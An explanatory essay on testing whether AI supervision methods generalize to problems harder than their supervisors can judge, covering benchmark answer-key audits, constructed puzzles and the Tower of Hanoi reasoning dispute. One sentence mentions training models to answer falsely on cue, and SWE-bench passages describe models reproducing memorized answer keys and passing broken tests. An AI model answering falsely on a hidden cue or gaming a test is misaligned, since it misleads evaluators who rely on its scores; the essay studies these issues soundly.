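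These results may differ because "harder" means something different in each. A harder planning problem needs more steps of the same kind. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a similar task, in which a model learns a step-by-step procedure. Models trained on a range of problems that included simple examples solved problems more complex than any in their training set, but without the simple examples, they failed to generalize at all. Harder competition mathematics may instead need an idea that the easier problems never used. If so, success on a stand-in made of longer versions of familiar problems would be little evidence that a method works on a proof that depends on new ideas.

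The newer work does not give developers a single recovery rate to apply to a new method. The 70% to 100% range describes particular models, datasets and training methods, so anyone using an expert tier has to measure recovery again for their own method.

### Keeping hard labels out of every choice

The experiment by Sun and colleagues nearly follows the four steps, because it kept the answers to MATH problems at levels 4 and 5 out of training. But Sun and colleagues chose which saved version of each reinforcement-learning model to report by measuring accuracy on 500 validation problems drawn from all five levels, so hard labels still influenced the result.

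Using the hard labels to choose among a few saved versions probably introduces only a small bias, but nobody could choose this way on target problems, which have no answer key. A stricter experiment would choose the version using problems at levels 1 to 3, then test it once against the labels for levels 4 and 5. Running both procedures would show how much the hard labels had helped.

Other studies leaked information in similar ways. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* chose which saved version of each model to use by its accuracy on the test set. Hase and colleagues set the model's maximum answer length partly by looking at accuracy on hard test questions, to leave enough room for long solutions. These choices are ordinary in machine learning and do little harm when the aim is to compare methods, but they matter more when the experiment is supposed to imitate people who have no labels for hard problems.

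The expert tier also needs its own score. One of the best reinforcement-learning models of Sun and colleagues scored 34.0% on a test of all five levels, up from 28.8% before reinforcement learning. Their scores for each part imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. The model solved 23 more easy problems than before (128, up from 105) but only three more hard ones (42, up from 39), a gain that could easily be chance. Their other approach, which used the reward model to weigh many proposed solutions, had a clearer advantage on hard problems, but the overall score of 34.0% doesn't show this difference.

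### Two stand-ins for research tasks

Exam questions have short answers that a computer can score, so they are poor stand-ins for tasks like judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues propose two others.

Some tasks are easy for an expert to supervise and hard for anyone else. An experienced economist might see quickly that a study's data cannot support its claim, while a student finds the study convincing. Researchers can have students supervise a model, compare the model's judgments with the economist's, and measure how much a new method of supervision helps. Because they choose both groups, they know roughly how large the gap in ability is. (The economist may also be wrong, or may disagree with other economists.)

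Although the expert takes no part in training, a language model has probably read economics textbooks and published criticism of many studies, so it may have learned from experts what the students could not teach it. Bowman and colleagues had a related worry about their multiple-choice questions, which resemble material common on the web. There is no such expert literature for target problems. Students also lack knowledge that other people have, whereas people facing a target problem may lack a concept that nobody has formed yet.

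Research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, addresses the problem of memory because the model should not have read the conclusion or the arguments about it. It also provides a realistic task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving a model the notes and code from a finished project and comparing how well it continues the work with how well people did. They also suggest training models on several easier tasks to see which training leads to the best judgments about research whose outcome is known.

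The supply of such projects is limited and shrinks whenever a developer trains a new model on more recent data. Bowkis and colleagues note that weaker models with earlier cutoffs would have more projects available, but those models are less similar to the ones developers want to validate. Publication dates can also be misleading, because a talk or early draft may have revealed the result months earlier. A model with a search engine could look the result up.

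Completed research is also a selected sample, because people finished these projects and were satisfied enough with the answers to publish them. Questions that nobody could answer are much less likely to appear, although they most resemble the target problems. A good score on completed research is therefore evidence about questions that people can settle with enough time.

The two stand-ins can offset some of each other's weaknesses. Another proposal from Bowkis and colleagues combines them by having non-experts work with AI agents on research problems completed after the cutoff. Using non-experts creates a known gap in ability, and using recent problems makes the model less likely to be repeating what experts wrote.

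### Outperforming one supervisor and outperforming all of them

Suppose the teachers judge 60% of the 400 research proofs correctly and their marker judges 85% correctly. The 25-point difference has a standard error of about three points, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The marker has clearly done more than reproduce the teachers' judgments, and if it also beats the untrained model by a wide margin, some of the improvement is due to the training. An expert tier can show this much about any supervisor less able than the people who wrote the answer key.

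The committee could repeat the test with better supervisors. Undergraduates might get 75% and their marker 88%, and doctoral students might get 85% and their marker 90%. In these invented results, the marker is always more accurate than its supervisor, but it removes a shrinking share of the supervisor's errors. It removes 25 of 40 points for the teachers, 13 of 25 for the undergraduates and 5 of 15 for the doctoral students. A method with this record might not improve on specialists' judgment. The committee would have more reason to expect an improvement if the share had stayed near 60%.

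The next test in the series would use the specialists as supervisors, so it would need an answer key from someone more accurate than they are. If the test used the specialists' own key, a marker would lose a point each time it was right and they were wrong, so it could at best match them. The claim that a method outperforms every supervisor covers this case, which is the one the committee faces with the Yang–Mills proof.

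## Wrong answer keys and expert disagreement on the hardest questions

The test with 400 research proofs treats the specialists' verdicts as correct, but specialists make mistakes. Auditors recently rechecked several of the hardest public benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models) and found faults in a large share of the questions.

### What the auditors checked

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that a question could go forward only if leading AI models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Experts then reviewed these in two rounds, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models. The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last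 Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* that the experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

Three groups have since rechecked the answers. FutureHouse used one of its AI tools for searching scientific literature, along with human experts, to compare the text-only chemistry and biology answers with published research. There were 321 of these questions, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*. Phan and colleagues later had experts review answers in biology, chemistry and health. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole set. They passed a question only if they had positive evidence that both its wording and answer were sound. When a faulty question looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and a third group decided between them.

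FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a researcher several hours each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them by May 2026. Human reviewers then checked the problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected version in June.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro contain programming tasks from real software projects. The answer key for each task is a set of hidden tests, and a model's code counts as correct if it passes them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit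 of that set. An automated filter picked out suspicious tasks, then AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task.

| Benchmark and auditor | Questions checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse | 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology | Literature contradicts 29% ± 3.7 of answers |
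| Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues | A subset in biology, chemistry and health | Experts dispute about 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 passed, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| FrontierMath, Epoch AI | All 350 | 135 corrected and 12 removed (42%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 138 of 500, often failed by o3 | 59.4% flawed |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI | 286 of 731, picked by a filter | 200 broken according to the agent review, 249 according to the engineers |

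These percentages are not directly comparable. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is 82 of the 138 tasks audited, all of which a strong model kept failing, and we would expect most of the faulty tests to be among them. Those 82 tasks are about 16% of all 500, and the audit did not cover the remaining 362. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all 731 tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

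Some of the 1,143 revised questions in Humanity's Last Exam had a fault only in the worked explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, but many had faults that did. On text questions whose wording or answer had changed, the seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results table gained 30 to 40 percentage points in accuracy. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Across the full text-only set, the gains were about 8 to 11 points. The corrections broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged, so scores from the faulty key were more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring their accuracy.

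### How selecting for difficulty collects mistakes

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong answer key from a set of elementary arithmetic problems. Someone has 14 bags of cookies, with 28 cookies and 86 candies in total, and the question is how many bags of cookies there are. The recorded answer is 2. A model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong, so anyone collecting questions that models fail would keep this one.

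Suppose we start with 1,000 candidate questions, of which 50 (5%) have wrong keys. Models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly and fail the other 190. They also fail all 50 questions with wrong keys, if we assume that they never give the same wrong answer as the key. Keeping only the failures leaves 240 questions, and 50 of them, about 21%, have wrong keys. In general, if a fraction e of keys are wrong and models answer a fraction a of the sound questions correctly:

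share of wrong keys among the failures = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The share of wrong keys grows as models improve. If the models answer 95% of the sound questions correctly, they fail only 47.5 of them on average, and about 51% of the remaining questions have wrong keys. This happens because the filter removes more of the sound questions while the number of wrong keys stays the same.

Humanity's Last Exam kept about 13,000 questions from 70,000 attempts, or 19%. If each attempt had been a different question and 5% of the keys had been wrong, 3,500 wrong keys would have passed the filter and made up about 27% of the questions kept. The expert review that followed should have removed many of them, but a reviewer with a few minutes per question would have missed others. FutureHouse also blamed the incentive for question writers to find questions that a model would get wrong. One question asked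 for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the recorded answer was oganesson, of which people have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that chemists expect oganesson to be a solid.

A benchmark can reach the same condition without any filter, because as models improve, faulty questions make up more of their remaining failures. Vendrow and colleagues rechecked samples from 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored well. For most of these benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty questions. But some were real failures that people had been dismissing as noise. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Several leading models answered that "it" was the pen, but the correct answer was the coffee.

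This matters for easy-to-hard experiments that sort questions by how models perform on them. The ranking built from the results of thousands of language models would place the cookie question among the hardest, since good models fail it. Minimum description length would too, because models would give the recorded answer a low probability. An expert tier chosen either way will include mislabeled easy questions, so a drop in accuracy on that tier may partly reflect errors in its answer key. Sorting by the level of the subject matter avoids this particular problem. FrontierMath's tiers follow the level of the mathematics, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists corrections or removals for 19 of the 50 problems in the top tier (38%) and 128 of the 300 in the lower ones (43%), a difference small enough to be chance.

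### What random mistakes do to the measures

Suppose the verdicts in the key are wrong at rate e, and that a wrong verdict is equally likely whether or not the model judges that proof correctly. For a yes-or-no question, a correct answer matches the key when the key is right, and an incorrect answer matches it when the key is wrong. If the model's true accuracy is A, then:

measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + (1 − 2e)A

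If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, a marker that is right 85% of the time scores 78%, and a perfect marker scores 90%. A committee that knew the verdicts' error rate could calculate a marker's true accuracy from its score, but the result is sensitive to the rate it uses. A score of 78% implies a true accuracy of about 81% if 5% of the verdicts are wrong, and 90% if 15% are. Published estimates of the error rate for biology and chemistry in Humanity's Last Exam differ by more than 10 percentage points.

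Comparisons between models hold up better. The performance gap recovered (PGR) divides the student's gain over its weak supervisor by the gain of a fully supervised model, the ceiling. If we put the measured accuracies into its formula, the e cancels in each subtraction and the factor (1 − 2e) cancels in the division:

measured PGR = (1 − 2e)(Student − Weak supervisor) / ((1 − 2e)(Ceiling − Weak supervisor)) = true PGR

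In the earlier example, the supervisor, student and ceiling had accuracies of 60%, 69% and 75%, for a PGR of 0.6. With 10% of the keys wrong, they score 58%, 65.2% and 70%. The PGR is still 0.6 (7.2/12) because both gaps shrink by the same factor, and the supervision gap recovered (SGR) is unchanged for the same reason. Both measures also stay the same on open-ended questions, as long as models almost never match a wrong key, because every accuracy is then multiplied by (1 − e).

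The PGR estimate becomes noisier because the gap between supervisor and ceiling has shrunk from 15 points to 12, while the chance variation in the scores is about the same. To estimate the PGR as precisely as before, researchers would need roughly 1.6 times as many questions, or about 2.8 times as many if 20% of the keys were wrong.

(This covers mistakes in the labels used for scoring. If the ceiling model also trained on labels with mistakes, it may be less accurate than it should be, and the student will then appear to have closed more of the gap.)

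### When the key shares someone's mistakes

The cancellation depends on the key's mistakes being unrelated to the mistakes of everyone being scored. That is a strong assumption, because the people who write a key may have read the same textbooks as the supervisors and may share their mistaken beliefs.

Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, and the weak supervisor gives the same wrong answers as the key. The supervisor's score rises from 60% to 65% because its mistakes on those questions are marked correct. If the student is right on three-fifths of them, it loses three points for its right answers and gains two for its wrong ones, so its score falls from 69% to 68%. If the ceiling model is right on four-fifths of them, its score falls from 75% to 72%. The PGR falls from 0.6 to 3/7, or about 0.43, because the student loses points where it corrects the supervisor.

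The opposite happens if the key contains the same mistakes the student makes. Suppose the student is wrong on all of the mislabeled questions, while the other two are right on two-fifths of them. The student's measured score rises by five points and the others' scores rise by one, which raises the PGR to about 0.87.

| Wrong keys | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
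| None | 60% | 69% | 75% | 0.60 |
| 5%, unrelated to anyone's mistakes | 59% | 67.1% | 72.5% | 0.60 |
| 5%, all shared with the supervisor | 65% | 68% | 72% | 0.43 |
| 5%, all shared with the student | 61% | 74% | 76% | 0.87 |

An audit that reported only the 5% error rate would not tell a researcher which of the last three rows applied.

A model that has seen an answer key can reproduce its faults. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified require a detail that the task description never mentions, such as a function with a particular name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included information from the project's release notes about an option that the tests required but the description didn't mention. All the leading models OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions.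 On such tasks, a model that has memorized the key can outscore a model that is better at programming but hasn't memorized it.

Comparing a model's score with 1 − e, where e is the key's error rate, is a partial check for shared mistakes. If the key's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model can score much above 1 − e only by luck. A higher score suggests that the model shares some of the key's mistakes, or that the estimate of e is too high. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model at 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have seen the solutions, or the tests may have been too weak to catch an incomplete fix (a fault OpenAI also found). Either way, its score overstates how many tasks it completed properly.

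### Mistakes and real disputes

Correcting the cookie question takes no expertise, and nobody would defend the recorded answer. Many faults in harder questions are less clear. Zhai and colleagues revised a question about a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the second model accepts a drafted word if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because computer chips handle drafting and checking slightly differently, so the results do not match exactly. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is right for the algorithm as written, but an engineer who had measured the rate on real chips might still defend the original.

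FutureHouse's audit had a category for such cases. Ríos reports that the literature contradicted roughly 30% of the answers and supported 50%, while about 20% depended on interpretation. Counting that 20% as either contradicted or supported would greatly change the apparent quality of the key.

Phan and colleagues call their 18% a rate of expert disagreement. This differs from an error rate because a dissenting expert may be wrong, and experts who agree with the key may all be wrong. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, but such a rule can flag many correct answers. If three reviewers each mistakenly reject 5% of correct answers, independently of one another, at least one will object to about 14% of the answers, while a majority will object to fewer than 1%. Differences in the rule, the questions and the method could explain much of the gap between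 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. Across all subjects, Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement at 15.4%.

Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions uncertain because experts could not resolve a disagreement, the question needed unusual assumptions, or their reviewers lacked the relevant knowledge. Of the mathematics questions that did not pass the first check, about 60% turned out to have valid answers and 37% invalid ones, so experts could usually decide. In engineering and the humanities, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the answers stayed uncertain, partly because the team's experts came from mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences. But physics, one of their fields, had a similar share of uncertain answers.

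Wrong answer keys and expert disagreements need different treatment in validation. Once someone corrects a wrong key, the question is a normal test item again. A question that experts dispute has no reliable label, so it resembles the target problems that the test set is meant to stand in for.

### Repairing a key

The most direct remedy is to have a second specialist solve each problem without seeing the recorded answer. If two specialists each misjudge 10% of the proofs, independently, they will agree on 82% of them, and only about 1.2% of those shared verdicts will be wrong. If half of each specialist's mistakes come from a misconception that both hold, about 6% of the shared verdicts will be wrong. The extra solutions also take a lot of time. If a typical FrontierMath problem takes five hours, solving each of the 350 problems once more would take a mathematician nearly a year.

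Auditors can save time by checking only the questions on which a model disagrees with the key. Vendrow and colleagues did this by inspecting every question that at least one of several models got wrong. They note that their count of faulty questions is a lower bound, because this method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key. The OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified also concentrated on failures, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct code but not tests that accept incomplete code.

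Checking only disagreements also changes which mistakes remain. Suppose 100 of a key's 1,000 verdicts on proofs are wrong, and a marker is right on 85% of the proofs, with mistakes unrelated to the key's. The marker disagrees with 85 of the wrong verdicts and agrees with the other 15. If auditors recheck every disagreement and always decide correctly, they fix the 85 and miss the 15. The marker's score rises from 78% to 86.5%, which is much closer to its true accuracy of 85% but slightly too high. A second marker that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes scores only about 84% against the repaired key. The 15 remaining errors all favor the first marker and any model that makes similar mistakes.

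Using a model to propose the repairs could increase this advantage, because a tired expert may accept a wrong correction that comes with a convincing argument. Zhai and colleagues used models both to propose repairs and to check them, though experts made the final decisions and did not treat agreement among models as proof. The team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gain of 34 points on the revised questions was in the middle of the range, so there is no sign that the repairs favored it. The repairs could still have favored all of the models over a person, if models tend to make the same mistakes. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the two reviews differed most on tests that accept incomplete work. Engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review for 4.1%. This is only one audit, but the fault that the agents reported less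 often is one that raises models' scores.

A random sample of the questions that nobody has flagged can show how much an audit missed. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) uses this design to check the answer key for a task where models turn questions into database queries. Human auditors reviewed all 73 questions with a suspected fault, 40 chosen at random from 130 that an earlier check had examined without suspecting the key, and 40 from the 305 on which the test had never rejected a model's answer. The researchers fixed their rule for interpreting the results before anyone labeled a question. The suspicions would count as supported only if at least 40% of the flagged questions were faulty and that rate was at least 25 percentage points above the rate in the group of 130. If the difference was under 10 percentage points, the researchers would withdraw their claim about faulty keys.

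If auditors checked 40 of the 305 questions and found no faults, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of the group were faulty. That would still allow up to about 20 faulty questions.

None of these methods settles a real dispute, so the committee should report disputed proofs separately. Suppose its two specialists agree on 340 of the 400 proofs, and the marker matches them on 306, or 90%. If the agreed verdicts are right, the marker's accuracy on all 400 is between 76.5% and 91.5%, depending on how it did on the other 60. The disputed proofs are probably more like the Yang–Mills proof than the other 340 are, so the committee should not leave them out to get a single, more impressive figure.

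## Constructed hard problems with known answers

If a problem's maker decides the answer before writing the question, specialists don't have to label it. The problem can then be too hard for every specialist and still have a reliable key, so it can be used to test whether the marker outperforms specialists, which the expert tier could not do. Suppose someone plants one error in each of 100 correct proofs, and specialists find 70 of the errors while the marker finds 90 with no more false alarms. The marker has outperformed the specialists, since a model that only reproduced their judgments would have found about 70.

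### Hiding an answer or enlarging a puzzle

We can build a hard problem with a known answer by choosing the answer first. For example, we can multiply the primes 83 and 97 and ask for the factors of the product, 8,051. Making this problem takes one multiplication, while a solver who tries each prime in turn needs 23 divisions to find a factor. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

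The committee could treat proofs the same way. It could collect 200 long proofs that a computer has already checked in Lean and plant an error in 100 of them, perhaps by reversing an inequality. It would then have 200 verdicts without consulting a referee. (Researchers also plant answers in models, by training them to answer falsely on cue.)

The other way is to take a puzzle that an algorithm can solve and make it bigger. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. If the disks are numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 3, the solution has seven moves:

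1. Disk 1 to the third peg
2. Disk 2 to the second peg
3. Disk 1 to the second peg
4. Disk 3 to the third peg
5. Disk 1 to the first peg
6. Disk 2 to the third peg
7. Disk 1 to the third peg

Moves 1 to 3 clear the two smaller disks out of the way, move 4 shifts the largest, and moves 5 to 7 put the smaller ones back on top. The same plan works for any number of disks:

moves for n disks = 2 × (moves for n − 1 disks) + 1 = 2^n − 1

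The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 15 moves with four disks and 1,023 with ten. A short program can list the solution at any practical size, and a simulator can check a model's moves one by one.

Both approaches can produce as many new problems as needed, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answer to a particular one. It may still have memorized the method. For example, many programming textbooks explain how to solve the Tower of Hanoi.

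### What makes a problem hard

Problems can be hard for several reasons, and a program can vary some of them much more easily than others:

| Source of difficulty | Example in a proof | Varying it with a program |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The proof has 1,147 pages | Easy: use larger numbers or more disks |
| Dependent steps | Every later step relies on the first lemma | Easy: require a longer chain of moves |
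| Distracting material | Half the lemmas play no part in the result | Easy: add irrelevant facts |
| Rare knowledge | One step uses a theorem that few people know | Limited: someone has to supply the knowledge |
| Missing concept | The proof needs an idea nobody has had | Not possible if the maker must know the answer |
| Unclear question | People disagree about what would count as a proof | Not possible with a fixed grading rule |

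A problem's size and its number of dependent steps often increase together, but they make it hard in different ways. In a list of 1,023 separate multiplications, one mistake makes only one answer wrong. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, and one illegal move makes the whole solution invalid. If a model makes each move correctly with probability 99.9%, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete all 1,023 moves correctly only about 36% of the time.

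The generators in *OMEGA*, a collection of constructed mathematics problems, typically measure complexity by quantities such as matrix size, the number of operations, the number of letters to arrange and the highest power in a polynomial. Research is often hard for other reasons. Physicists in 1880 lacked the concepts that later replaced the aether, so longer calculations could not have corrected their belief in it. Deciding what a research paper implies can be hard even when the paper is short.

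### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple used enlarged puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles because models may have seen the answers to popular mathematics benchmarks. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used three others:

- In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers on a single row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other color.
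- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. On River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although they were well short of their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not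 developed general problem-solving ability.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen, who credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so some of the models' zeros were on puzzles that cannot be solved. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and that it was full of errors, but his objection about River Crossing was correct.

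*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a boat for four or more people is enough for any number of pairs, while a boat for k people, where k is two or three, can handle at most 2k − 1 pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had added pairs and left the boat at three. Their simulator rejected illegal moves but did not test whether a legal solution existed. A computer could have tested this in moments. With six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on one of two banks, which gives 2^13, or 8,192, arrangements to search.

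Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space. They could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments), and he estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10. A 12-disk solution has 4,095 moves and would fit in about 41,000 tokens, but a 13-disk solution has 8,191 moves and would need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, however, and Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggested that models were choosing to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

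Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version of their paper, which drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. This is good evidence against Lawsen's explanation, because if a model had only cut its answer short, the moves it did list would have been correct.

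In a small test by Lawsen, several models wrote programs that solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data. Listing every move mostly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without error, and writing a program tests whether it knows a textbook algorithm, so a model can pass either test without discovering anything new.

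### What the re-tests found

Later experiments confirmed part of the original result. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) let a model make single moves through an interface and see the new position after each, but this did not prevent or delay the collapse.

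Results on River Crossing were very different once the puzzles had solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle most of the original models had failed. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat.

The puzzle with 100 pairs is 20 times as large as the one with five but needs far less thought, because a simple pattern solves it. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, which moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings. Everyone stays with their own agent, so nobody breaks the rule. In the five-pair puzzle, the boat holds only three people, so the solver has to split pairs and keep track of who is with whom.

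Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found something similar in Checkers Jumping. They gave several models the best strategy, had them make each move in a separate request, and took a vote among repeated answers. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run with 14 checkers on each side, in no run with 15, and in 96% of runs with 16. It was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, so voting selected the wrong answer on those few. The difficult moves were mostly different for each model. When Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 plan several moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed, it solved the 15-checker puzzle every time.

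On the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, errors were spread thinly across the moves. The 36% estimate for the ten-disk puzzle assumed that an error is equally likely at every move, which is roughly true for the Tower of Hanoi but far from true for Checkers Jumping.

I think the evidence supports only the narrower claim that several 2025 reasoning models could not reliably carry out long procedures, even when they had room to write the answer. The zero scores on River Crossing with six or more pairs are not evidence about the models' reasoning, and after the re-tests, there is little reason to treat a puzzle's size as a measure of its difficulty.

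### Checking the generator

The impossible crossings show that a constructed set can also have a faulty key, although nobody wrote down a wrong answer. The fault was assuming that every puzzle had a solution. Other generators have had different faults.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, a 2026 paper, trained small models on similar puzzles. Two of the models had identical scores on Checkers Jumping, and both had solved only the puzzles that started in the goal position. Comparing them with a program that did nothing would have exposed the fault, since it would have scored the same.

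The instructions can also differ from the grading rule. According to Lawsen, the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any. Finding the shortest one can be much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have attempted a harder problem than the one it was graded on.

Shojaee and colleagues also gave models an algorithm for Checkers Jumping and found that it barely helped. They took this as evidence that models struggle even to follow prescribed steps. But the algorithm searches by trying possible moves and backing out of dead ends, so following it could take many more steps than the solution has.

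Hidden answers need checking as well. Suppose someone multiplies 91 by 97, believing both are prime, and records them as the only factors of 8,827. A model that answers 7 × 1,261 is right, because 91 is 7 × 13, but its answer doesn't match the key. *OMEGA* describes its answers as correct by construction, yet some of its solution programs use approximate methods. One searches a grid of points for places where two curves cross, and it could miss two crossings close together if the grid is too coarse.

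The committee's planted errors could go wrong in similar ways. Reversing an inequality may leave a proof valid if later steps never use it. If 10 of the 100 changes are harmless, a perfect marker will pass those 10 proofs, have them counted as mistakes, and score 95% on the full set of 200. The committee could run the changed proofs through Lean, but Lean might reject a valid argument over a small formal slip, so someone would have to read the rejected lines.

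A marker might also learn to spot the editing instead of checking the mathematics, for example by noticing that a changed line doesn't match the notation around it. The committee can guard against this by making harmless edits to the 100 correct proofs, so that every proof contains a changed line. Even then, planted errors may not resemble the ones the committee needs to find. A mathematician who misunderstands a concept can make the same mistake throughout a proof, and no single line will look out of place.

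### Larger problems, new combinations and new strategies

Shojaee and colleagues varied only the size of each puzzle. *OMEGA* uses 40 generators to separate three ways a test problem can go beyond the training problems. The test problem can be larger but need the same method, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one. It can also combine two skills that the model practiced separately. For example, the model might train on finding common divisors of whole numbers and on finding roots of polynomials, then have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

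The remaining kind needs a new strategy. In one training problem, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do case by case. The test asks for the number of n-letter words when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The cases multiply as n grows, but there is a shortcut. With unlimited letters there would be 3^n words, and the only ones we cannot make are the three that repeat a single letter n times:

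number of words = 3^n − 3

For n = 5 the answer is 243 − 3, or 240.

*OMEGA* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 1,000 problems with reinforcement learning. Larger instances improved most, though the gains varied by problem type. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels and by 8 points on harder problems.

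In one setting, the model's accuracy on rotated polygons rose from 13% to about 80%, but its accuracy on new combinations of two practiced skills usually rose by only a few points. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots, while the two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points.

Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. One setting gained 10 points, but the model's working showed that it had used the old method on variants simple enough for that method to work. In a matrix-rank setting, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 70% to about 40%.

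These results support the earlier worry about using longer versions of familiar problems as stand-ins. The figures come from one small model, so they don't establish limits for the much stronger systems of 2026, but researchers can repeat the three-way comparison with any model. More recent puzzle studies still mostly vary size. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, at controlled levels of complexity.

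Even when hard problems are just larger versions of easy ones, they may test a model's willingness to do tedious work as well as its skill. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix-rank problems, the share of working spent on calculation fell from about 65% at the easiest level to below 40% at the hardest, while the share spent on guesses rose. The calculations it did make were more accurate at the harder levels. *OMEGA* attributes part of the decline to reluctance to do tedious calculations.

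The new strategies are also new only relative to the training problems. A model may have been trained on them earlier, as the 70% starting score on matrix rank suggests. Someone had to know each strategy to write the test, so the test cannot include an idea that nobody has had.

### Difficult or realistic

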